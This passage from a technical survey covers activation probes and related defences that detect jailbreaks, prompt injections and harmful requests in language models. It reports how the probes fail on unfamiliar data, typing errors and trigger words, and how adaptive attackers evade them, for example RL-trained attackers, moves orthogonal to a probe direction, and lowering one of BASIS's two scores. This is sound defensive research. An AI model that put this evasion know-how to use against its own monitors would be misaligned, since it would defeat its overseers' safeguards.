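L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_new(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_old(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²,

summed over every layer ℓ and shared token t, and averaged over the pairs. The original model's activations on the plain request stay fixed as the target. A similar term for harmless prompts keeps their activations where they were.

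Circuit breakers push activations away from a harmful state, while ACT pulls them towards a state in which the model already refuses. ACT therefore can't stop the model from answering harmful requests that it would answer even when asked plainly. Its jailbreak defence needed little data, about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts for each model.

Unlike the developers of probe-guided fine-tuning, Shah and colleagues tested their method against attackers adapted to it. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to attack each defended model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each harmful request, and one success counted as a break. For comparison, they trained models to respond to a disguised request with the same reasoning and answer they gave to the plain version. The table gives attack success rates and MMLU scores, in per cent, before and after each kind of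 training.

| Model | Attack success, ACT | Attack success, output training | MMLU, ACT | MMLU, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 → 1 | 94 → 1 | 83.1 → 75.2 | 83.1 → 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 30 | 80.3 → 75.0 | 80.3 → 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 → 14 | 100 → 36 | 60.9 → 57.4 | 60.9 → 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 → 33 | 88 → 57 | 69.6 → 66.9 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 → 0 | 97 → 15 | 75.9 → 70.1 | 75.9 → 73.5 |

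ACT was at least as robust as training on outputs on every model, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while training on outputs lowered them by at most 2.4. On GPT-OSS-20B, both methods stopped nearly every attack, so the larger drop from ACT brought no benefit. An operator would have to decide whether fewer jailbreaks are worth a noticeably less knowledgeable model. MMLU also does not measure other side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests that resemble disguised harmful ones.

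ACT's advantage seems to come from taking effect before the model starts to reason. When the researchers replaced a defended model's chain of thought with one that ended in a decision to comply, the ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models trained on outputs followed the reasoning and complied.

Much of the change ACT makes is a shift along a single direction, as with the refusal direction. Adding that direction to the undefended Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks. The false refusal rate was almost zero at moderate strength and about 21% at the highest. Subtracting the direction from the defended model undid the defence.

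Shah and colleagues also used ACT against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model is processing, such as a web page. ACT was much less effective here. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against the defended Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time, but a trained attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59% of examples. Across the five models, trained attackers succeeded on between 37% and at least 96% of examples. Training on outputs did better than ACT on only one model, Phi-4-reasoning, where it cut accuracy on the ordinary task from 69.6% to 6.7%. ACT also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on that task from 88.8% to 72.1%.

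The trained attackers were small models, with 1.5 billion parameters for prompt injection and 7 billion for jailbreaks. They learned only from the defended model's answers and the scores those answers received. The researchers did not test attackers who can compute directly how each change to the input affects the model's internals, as the attackers who defeated circuit breakers could.

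## Probes tested on inputs unlike their training data

Most of the probes described so far did well on test data from the same sources as their training data. This is weak evidence that they detect harm, because a probe can do well on such data by detecting any feature that separates the two classes. Suppose a developer trains a probe on 500 harmful questions and 500 harmless instructions. A probe that only detects whether the input is a question would be 100% accurate on held-out examples from the same two collections, but it would miss every example in a new collection of harmful instructions.

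Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, which means that a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but is not the property the label is meant to mark. The full stops in AdvBench were one possible shortcut. Testing probes on datasets they were not trained on can reveal others. The results of studies that do this seem contradictory at first.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

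The most pessimistic results come from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the final layer's activation at the last token of each request. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless requests. The classifier was more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two collections.

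They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three collections the probes had not seen. They describe the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but the drops were much larger on harmful inputs than on harmless ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions labelled almost everything harmless. It classified 94.6% of Dolly correctly but caught only 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench, where random guessing would have caught about half.

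Something like the invented example above may have happened here. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, while the harmful requests in AdvBench are mostly phrased as instructions. Wang and colleagues ran a series of controls to find out what their probes had learned.

They began with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. On data like their training data, these were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%, so high accuracy on such data is no evidence that a probe uses more than vocabulary. It also doesn't prove that the probe uses vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same score using different features.

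In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in the harmful requests with innocuous ones but kept the form of the requests. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful, although they were harmless.

Some trace of the original meaning might still have triggered the probes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rephrase the rewritten requests, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. The probes then classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, which rules out the meaning as the cause of the false alarms and points to the phrasing. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also rephrased the original harmful requests, because the probes might treat anything in GPT-4o's phrasing as harmless.

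A last control tested whether the probes react to individual alarming words. It used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain such words, like a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these requests.

The failures persisted across different layers, classifiers and models. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected between 23% and 46% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the rewritten requests as the support vector machine. Results were similar for models with and without safety training.

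When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models themselves were at least 96.5% accurate on each of four datasets. However, a model does further computation to answer that question, so the activation at the end of a request may not contain the answer if nobody has asked for it.

These experiments are good evidence that probes rely on shortcuts when every harmful training example comes from one collection and every harmless one from another. Training on such data does not penalise a probe for telling the collections apart by their style. The experiments do not show that all probes must rely on shortcuts.

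### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) took more care to keep shortcuts out of the training data. Their probes are trained to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, whether or not the user intends harm.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in pairs. For each pair, it first invented a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation with the same kinds of people and the same general subject. It then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the language, tone, style and approximate length the same so that they wouldn't reveal the label. The researchers discarded ambiguous examples and those dominated by telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial". Vocabulary still predicted the label after this filtering, since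 a classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate on the training data.

One study trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic data, and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and conversations in which a model used software tools. Messages averaged 99 tokens in the synthetic data but between 23 and 804 tokens in the test sets. The best type of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples.

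A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the same six datasets, so the probe must have used something beyond word frequencies. This comparison is more informative than the one with naive Bayes, because shortcuts based on vocabulary should fail on unfamiliar data.

Only two of the six datasets were wholly held out. The other four were a less strict test, because McKenzie and colleagues had already compared probe designs on separate examples from the same sources. On Aya Redteaming, a held-out set of prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. On the other held-out set, the mental health posts, they did worse than nearly all the language models used for comparison. The researchers did not know why, although they noticed many false alarms on very short posts that lacked context.

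GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly reproduce its criteria for what counts as high-stakes. Human reviewers agreed with its labels about 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

Even with this training data, a single word could cause a probe to misclassify a message. In one handwritten test, a user wondered whether it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the result.

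### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while an AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An unfamiliar writing style could lower all the scores equally, much as training against a frozen probe shifted all the activations. The probe could then miss every harmful input at the fixed threshold and still have an AUROC of 1.

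The balance of classes in the test sets has a similar effect. Each of the six datasets in the high-stakes study had equal numbers of both classes, so a shift in scores across a whole dataset would largely cancel out. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so any downward shift in scores reduces the number of requests the probe catches. Changing the threshold might therefore reverse some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell how much.

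The type of probe probably matters too. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining the tokens in a conversation. Probes that used only the last token, as in *False Sense of Security*, consistently performed poorly. The best probes averaged over every token, with or without weights. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, since moving the other probes to a middle layer had not fixed them.

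The tasks also differ in difficulty. The subject of a conversation often determines the stakes, so a medical emergency is high-stakes however someone describes it. Harmfulness depends more on the user's intent, and a toxicologist and a poisoner may use much the same words. Neither study varied only the task, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The better result is also less reassuring than it looks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe in the high-stakes study caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A simple model shows why this is compatible with an AUROC of 0.916. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages d apart. Then

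AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and detection at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The number 2.33 appears because the threshold must be that far above the harmless average for only 1% of harmless inputs to exceed it. An AUROC of 0.916 gives d = 1.95, so the threshold is above the average harmful score, and the detector catches about 35%. With an AUROC of 0.97 it would catch 63%, and with 0.99 it would catch 83%. The real scores need not follow bell curves, but 43% is not a surprising result.

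McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their probes could not be the only monitor if false alarms directly affected users. They suggest using the probes as the first stage of a cascade, perhaps with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. If the second detector were as large as the guarded model, sending it a fifth of the traffic would add about 20% to the running costs, compared with about 1% in the earlier example of a cascade.

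An easier way to improve a probe is to add training examples from the setting where it will run. As few as 32 labelled examples noticeably raised the AUROC, which suggests that much of the drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs comes from the training data.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much worse probes perform on unfamiliar data when they are trained on varied data. He assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information, and the rest included ordinary emails and questions.

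Developers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They mix all the data, divide it into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has served as the test set. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing, so a probe can gain from recognising the dataset. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing prevents this:

score for dataset i = performance on D_i of a classifier trained on every dataset except D_i.

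Fomin merged two closely related datasets and repeated the procedure for each of the resulting 17. For a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC (another name for the AUROC) was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B to 16.5 points for Qwen 3.5 2B. The official test sets that some datasets provide did not reveal this gap. The AUC on them was 0.997, because their examples came from the same sources as the training data.

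The drop in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy on one collection of prompt injections fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while accuracy on a mixed safety dataset fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results also depended on the model. On InjecAgent, which contains malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the instructions, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. An average over datasets is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on a particular new one.

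The AUC figures may somewhat overstate the loss in ranking accuracy, because Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers, each trained on different data, before calculating the AUC. If one classifier gave generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC would be lower even if each ranked its own test set well.

Comparing Fomin's results with those in *False Sense of Security* shows how much varied training data can help. Both studies put simple probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single harmful collection, and the probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the collection. Fomin's probe, trained on every dataset except the one being tested, caught 91%. It also did better on Dolly, with 99.6% correct. On HarmBench the improvement was smaller, from 8% or 29% to 43%. The probes differed in a few details,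 and some of Fomin's training data may closely resemble AdvBench. Fomin notes that when the datasets were built in similar ways, testing on the one left out understates how badly probes generalise.

#### How much shortcuts explain

Probes can use a shortcut, because the dataset a prompt comes from often reveals its label. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, and a classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. This shortcut can't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a better balance of both classes.

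To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin calculated each feature's *retention*:

r_j = min_i (w_j without dataset i / w_j).

Here w_j is the weight the classifier gives feature j when trained on all the datasets. If that weight is 2.0 but falls to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, the retention is 0.03, and the feature is useful mainly because of that dataset. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5 and so counted as shortcuts. With other reasonable cut-offs, the share of shortcuts ranged from 14% to 56%.

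Removing those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, since other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets made the probe 1.75 points worse on new data, with effects on individual datasets ranging from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The probe seems to detect attacks using some of the same information that identifies a dataset, so a developer can't delete that information without also weakening detection. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried raised overall performance by more than 0.7 points.

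Fine-tuned models, like probes, can learn shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to resist prompt attacks react to superficial patterns. Inserting a single word or symbol common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%.

### Requiring more than one piece of evidence

Probes that detect help with biological or chemical weapons are especially prone to relying on technical vocabulary, which legitimate scientists also use. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) observed that false alarms persisted even when the training data included plenty of harmless scientific text. They attributed this to how probes combine scores from different tokens.

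Their probes are *streaming* probes, which give a verdict as each token arrives rather than at the end of the conversation. The existing method averages the scores in a moving window of 16 tokens and gives most of the weight in training to the highest-scoring windows. A few sensitive terms close together can therefore decide the result.

He and colleagues instead averaged the eight highest windows during training:

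z = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window scores).

Suppose positive scores mean harmful, and a harmless text's eight highest windows score 4, 1 and then −2 six times. The maximum, 4, would make the text look harmful, but the average, −0.875, would not. Because the windows overlap, a token far enough from either end of the text belongs to 16 of them. One extremely high token score could therefore raise all eight, so the averaging rule does not strictly require evidence from several tokens. The method also penalises variation among the window scores on harmless training examples, with extra weight on the higher scores, which helps by discouraging isolated peaks.

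Across tests on biological and chemical subjects, He and colleagues report a gain of about 36% in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. On the chemistry tests, their method scored 1.6 to 7.9 points higher than the existing method, depending on the model, on a modified AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. On the six datasets from the high-stakes study, the gain was only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and the new method trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. They suggest that sustained evidence is harder to find in those conversations, which average about 300 tokens, against about 3,000 in the weapons data.

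The choice of activations made an even larger difference in chemistry, where reading the output of the multi-layer perceptrons instead of the residual stream raised the modified AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points. In biology, the output of the attention layers was better in two of the three models. The residual stream, which most other studies use, was never the best choice in these comparisons.

The new method still had trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms, because harmless discussion in them scores high throughout and so meets the requirement for sustained evidence.

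### Ordinary typing errors

An input can also differ only slightly from the training data. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested whether ordinary typing errors affect a probe for malicious requests. They trained a linear probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, using activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. They then changed an average of 3.3 characters in each test prompt, adding errors such as a wrong neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a changed final punctuation mark.

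| Measure | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Detection at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The AUC barely changed, but the share of malicious prompts the probe missed at the strictest setting rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Choosing a new threshold could not fully restore the original performance, because the errors had changed the ranking of some prompts as well as their scores.

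The model usually understood the text despite the errors. In a separate test of three models, another language model judged that the three had interpreted the original and mistyped prompts as the same request in 94.6% of cases. That figure includes results from a harsher condition, with an error in every second word.

To see why a probe is more sensitive than the model, David and colleagues measured how a single typing error changes the activations. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, with almost no change in length. The effect faded quickly, to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. For an activation of length R, a turn by an angle θ moves its tip by

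2R × sin(θ/2).

Turning an activation of length R by 50° moves it by 0.85R, enough to change a probe's score substantially. At the end of the message, ten tokens after a typical error, the activation had turned by only 4.7°, a move of 0.08R. The effect of changing the final punctuation has no later tokens over which to fade. One such change turned the activation there by 26°, close to the 35° between two unrelated prompts.

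Using more of the message largely solves the problem. Probes that used every token lost at most 0.5 points of detection at the 1% setting. A more powerful classifier that used only the last token lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the linear probe, so the weakness came from relying on the last token, not from the linear probe's simplicity. When every second word contained an error, how the probe combined tokens mattered more. Two probes that gave extra weight to the most informative tokens lost about 4 points, while one that gave all tokens equal weight lost 17.

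A developer who wants to keep reading a probe at a single token can train it on mistyped examples. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. A better remedy was to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens, a *suffix*, to the user's message and read the probe at the end of it. The suffix moves the reading position away from the errors, while attention still carries information forward from the whole message. The system then discards the suffix and generates its answer from the original message.

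With the suffix, detection was 99.3% on clean text and 98.7% on mistyped text. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for one request and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the system processed 32 requests at once.

Typing errors are a minor problem compared with new kinds of data. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on datasets containing both classes, the probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, even without typing errors. The suffix raised this to 47.2%. These tests did not involve attackers who adapt to the probe, who might introduce typing errors deliberately.

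### Asking the model to classify the input

If any fixed suffix helps, a suffix that asks the model to judge the request might help more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared seven suffixes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and always tested on a benchmark left out of training. To calculate the AUC, they ranked each benchmark's malicious prompts against a shared pool of harmless ones.

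Each suffix tested a different explanation. An irrelevant fact about the ocean tested whether any extra text helps. An instruction to read the message carefully tested the effect of paying attention without making a decision. Other suffixes were instructions to classify the message, by its grammar or length, as "malicious" or "benign", or as "A" or "B" with no explanation of what the letters meant.

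The table shows the change in percentage points compared with using no suffix. "Detection" is the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Suffix | Llama AUC | Llama detection | Qwen AUC | Qwen detection | Gemma AUC | Gemma detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +1.2 | +4.2 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
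| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the AUC by up to about 4 points. Meaningless and meaningful labels differed by less than one point in each model. The neutral suffix, an instruction to read carefully, had little effect on the AUC. The classification suffixes did better than this neutral suffix, a stricter baseline than no suffix, in 38 of 52 comparisons on individual datasets. David and Fomin do not claim any specific benefit from classification for Qwen, whose AUC was already high.

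The suffix's wording mattered much more at the strict threshold. On Llama, the suffix that named the real classes raised average detection from 31% to 51%, while the one that used letters lowered it to about 23%. A developer who looked only at the AUC would think the two suffixes equivalent and might choose the one that lowers detection in deployment.

In some individual results, the gap between AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is even wider. With the meaningful suffix, the Gemma probe had an AUROC of 0.916 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret from a model, but it caught only 3.8% of the attempts at that false-positive rate. In the high-stakes study, the mean AUROC was also 0.916, and the detection rate was 43%.

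The suffixes also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens. AUC gains, averaged over five suffixes, ranged from 0.4 to 4.5 points across models and probe types. The best suffix varied by probe, and suffixes that asked about length or asked the model to read carefully often beat those that asked about malice.

To look for an explanation, David and Fomin found the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on malicious ones, separately for each source of attacks. In Gemma, these directions were almost unrelated without a suffix, with a mean cosine of 0.18. With a classification suffix, the cosine rose to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources worked much better on the others. This doesn't explain the results for Llama. Its directions already transferred well without a suffix, but adding one still raised its AUC more than Gemma's.

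The results do not show that asking for a classification makes the model reveal whether a request is harmful, and David and Fomin explicitly decline to claim this. The probe always learns from examples labelled as malicious or harmless, whatever the suffix, which changes only the activations from which the probe learns. However, the success of the letters A and B rules out the possibility that the gain comes from words about attacks in the suffix.

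The probes may still rely on shortcuts in the prompts. Five of the nine malicious benchmarks contain no harmless prompts, so the test compares their prompts with harmless ones from other sources. A probe that only detected text unlike ordinary chat would do well on this comparison. The study did not include harmless requests phrased like attacks, on which the probes in *False Sense of Security* failed badly.

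The suffix asks the model to classify the text, which may make many of the text's properties, including its style and format, easier for a probe to read. Or it may prompt the model to make the safety judgement it learned in training, even when safety isn't mentioned. David and Fomin propose repeating the experiment with a property unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. A similar gain there would favour the first explanation.

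## Probe defences tested by attackers who know them

An attacker who knows about a probe can search for requests that the probe misses and the model still answers. Such requests can exist because the probe's score and the model's answer come from different calculations. The tests with typing errors and unfamiliar datasets did not cover this kind of attack, because nobody had chosen their inputs to get past the probe.

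### Why a gap can exist

A probe blocks every request whose score passes a threshold. The developer wants to block the requests that would get a harmful answer, which is a different set. There are four possible combinations:

| | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The model would give a harmful answer | Correctly blocked | Harmful answer reaches the user |
| The model would not give a harmful answer | Unnecessarily blocked | Correctly allowed |

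A developer can measure unnecessary blocking by running the probe on many harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The top right cell, the gap that attackers look for, is much harder to measure because a developer can only test requests that somebody has already thought of.

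Suppose a probe catches all 500 harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate were 0.6%, the chance of it catching all 500 would be 0.994^500, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 0.6%, but not that it is zero. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but if even a tiny share are harmful requests that the probe misses, an attacker has many to find.

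The 0.6% limit also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and attackers have good reason to try different ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) notes that jailbreak strategies change over time, which can make detectors substantially worse.

Geometry is also a reason to expect a gap. A linear probe scores an activation by its projection onto one direction, so it can't detect a harmful change that leaves that projection the same, just as the Safety Polytope can miss a harmful feature that none of its facets involves. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an activation can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

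In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) considers defences that decide whether to act by comparing one layer's activation with a harmless reference. Mitra argues that any such defence will not act if an attacker can move the activation into the region it treats as harmless. This is close to true by definition, but it applies to many published methods, including some that check every token.

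Attackers may not be able to find such inputs in practice, because they control the text, not the activations, and a change that hides the harm from the probe might also stop the model from giving a useful answer. Still, published attacks have defeated several defences of this kind. Developers can look for such inputs themselves using automated red-teaming, as Google did for its Gemini probes, or human red-teamers, as Anthropic did for its cascade.

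### Response-time probing and the choice of layer

Some attacks supply the opening of the model's answer, and the activations at the end of the prompt can then resemble those for a harmless request. To counter this, Mitra proposes *response-time probing*, which reads the activations over the first five tokens the model itself writes. If the probe's score is too high, the system stops the answer and substitutes a refusal.

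The June 2026 version of the paper reported tests on seven models, including some against attackers who took the probe into account. In November, Mitra added a notice saying that the results were unsupported because of errors in the evaluation code. The argument about single-layer defences doesn't depend on those results, but there is currently no good evidence of how well response-time probing works, with or without an adaptive attacker.

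The withdrawn results included a comparison of layers, and other studies can help answer the question of how to choose one. Developers often choose the layer where a probe scores best in cross-validation on the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and takes the earliest layer with the highest score. But many options can tie for the highest score. With 100 examples per class, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that the AUROC was about 1 for every setting of a control that limits the size of the probe's weights. The training score then gives no reason to prefer one setting over another, so the choice depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

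The same can happen when choosing a layer. Activations in the earliest layers still closely reflect the individual words. If the harmful and harmless training examples use different words, a probe on an early layer can separate them perfectly, and a rule that favours early layers will select it. The probe then does badly on new data where the words no longer distinguish harmful from harmless examples.

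*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection on six models and found that those on the earliest layers transferred worst to new applications. The middle layer was best for three models and within 0.04 AUROC of the best layer for two more. In the sixth, Qwen3.5, the best layers were early and beat the middle one by 0.08. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where probes recognised HarmBench's harmful requests well at intermediate layers and less well near either end of the network.

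The middle layers are therefore a sensible default, but a developer would do better to compare layers on a dataset not used in training. This matters for security as well as accuracy, since an attacker can easily reword a request while keeping its meaning.

### Tracking a prompt through every layer

Zhang and colleagues, who found that informed attackers could defeat the Safety Polytope as a detector, designed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a detector that doesn't rely on any single layer. At each layer, MTK ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful, by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten closest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the 20 closest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, it is 25.5.

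Repeating this at every layer gives a sequence of numbers. Harmless prompts usually stayed close to the harmless references throughout. Jailbreaks tended to start nearer the harmful references in the middle layers, then drift towards the harmless ones. MTK learns what sequences from harmless prompts look like and flags unusual ones, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

The attackers in the main test had full access to the model and the detector, and adapted their attack to each detector. Each detector's threshold flagged about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Four earlier detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks on Llama 2 and none of those on Vicuna, another open model. One of the four, which measured similarity to a refusal direction, caught 4% on Llama 2. MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna.

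Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many attacks both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection. The estimates for MTK were 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for the other detectors. They multiplied the attack's success rate against the model by the share of attacks the detector missed, which assumes the two are unrelated. If the attacks that work best are also the hardest to detect, the true figures for MTK could be as high as 24% and 15%.

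A bigger uncertainty is how strong the attack on MTK was. The other detectors have smooth scores, so an attacker can calculate how a change to the prompt would alter them. MTK's score depends on an ordering, which prevents that calculation, so the attackers had to target an approximation of the score. Zhang and colleagues tried three approximations on Llama 2, each at nine settings, and the estimated rate of undetected success never exceeded 19%. A better approximation might raise that rate, so MTK's lead may partly reflect how hard it is to attack with existing tools.

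MTK also flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, while one of the other detectors flagged 32%. However, a quarter of MTK's harmless references were prompts of this type, from the same collection as the test prompts. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data usually reduced their false alarms, but often made them miss more attacks.

### BASIS: will the model obey the injection?

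A prompt injection does no harm if the model ignores it, but most injection detectors reject the input anyway. If a shop uses a model to sort customer reviews, for example, a review with a hidden instruction would go unsorted even when the model would have sorted it correctly. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries to reject an input only when the injection would work.

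BASIS reads the model's attention rather than its residual stream. The attention part of each layer consists of several *heads*, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens. For each head, BASIS calculates

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data),

where S_ins is the weight on the developer's instructions and S_data is the weight on the document or other outside material. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the instructions, 0.6 on the document and 0.1 on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.33. A low value means that the head is mostly attending to the document.

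Two linear probes then use these ratios before the model writes anything. The *existence probe* estimates whether the document contains an injection, and the *breach probe* estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores pass their thresholds.

Detecting an injection is quite different from predicting whether it will succeed. Across six models and four tasks, the breach probe predicted which injections would succeed with an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for the existence probe's score. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about ten attention heads, while the breach probe used between 100 and 300.

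Separating the questions avoids many unnecessary rejections. When Qwen3-8B judged the sentiment of a text under the most basic instructions, 322 of 500 injections failed without any defence. Detectors that looked only for an injection rejected 86% to 100% of the failed injections, depending on the detector and the wording of the instructions. BASIS rejected at most 12.4% of them.

Qin and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on this task with moderately robust instructions. They gave the attackers access to the probes' scores and used two search programs, each of which attacked one probe at a time.

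| Attack | Attempts | Succeeded without a defence | Succeeded despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injections | 500 | 50 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Program A, aimed at the breach probe | 50 | 45 | 12 (24%) |
| Program B, aimed at the breach probe | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Program A, aimed at the existence probe | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Program B, aimed at the existence probe | 50 | 49 | 0 |

The rise from 0.6% to 24% overstates how much worse BASIS became, because the model on its own resisted 90% of the ordinary injections but only 10% of the attacks in the second row. Of the injections that would have worked without BASIS, it missed 3 of 50 (6%) in the ordinary test and 12 of 45 (27%) in the worst adaptive one, which is still a serious loss of protection.

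The zeros are encouraging but not conclusive, because a defence that let through 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 50. The statistical margin for the worst case is roughly 14% to 37%. The adaptive tests also covered only one model, one task and one set of instructions.

BASIS also has a structural weakness, because it rejects an input only when both scores are high and an attacker has to lower just one of them. The breach probe keeps BASIS from rejecting many inputs that would have done no harm, but those 12 attacks succeeded by evading it. The existence probe alone might have stopped them, but it would also have rejected all the injections that the model was going to ignore.

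### Activation watermarking and secret keys

The attackers of MTK and BASIS could examine the actual detector. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to deny attackers an exact copy to practise on. Many providers run models and external classifiers that are openly available. An attacker can download both and search in private for a request that gets past them, so the provider never sees the failed attempts.

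Keeping an ordinary probe's weights private doesn't help much if the model itself is public. Training finds a direction that already exists in the model, so an attacker who trains another probe on the same model will find a similar direction. An input that evades the attacker's probe will probably evade the original too.

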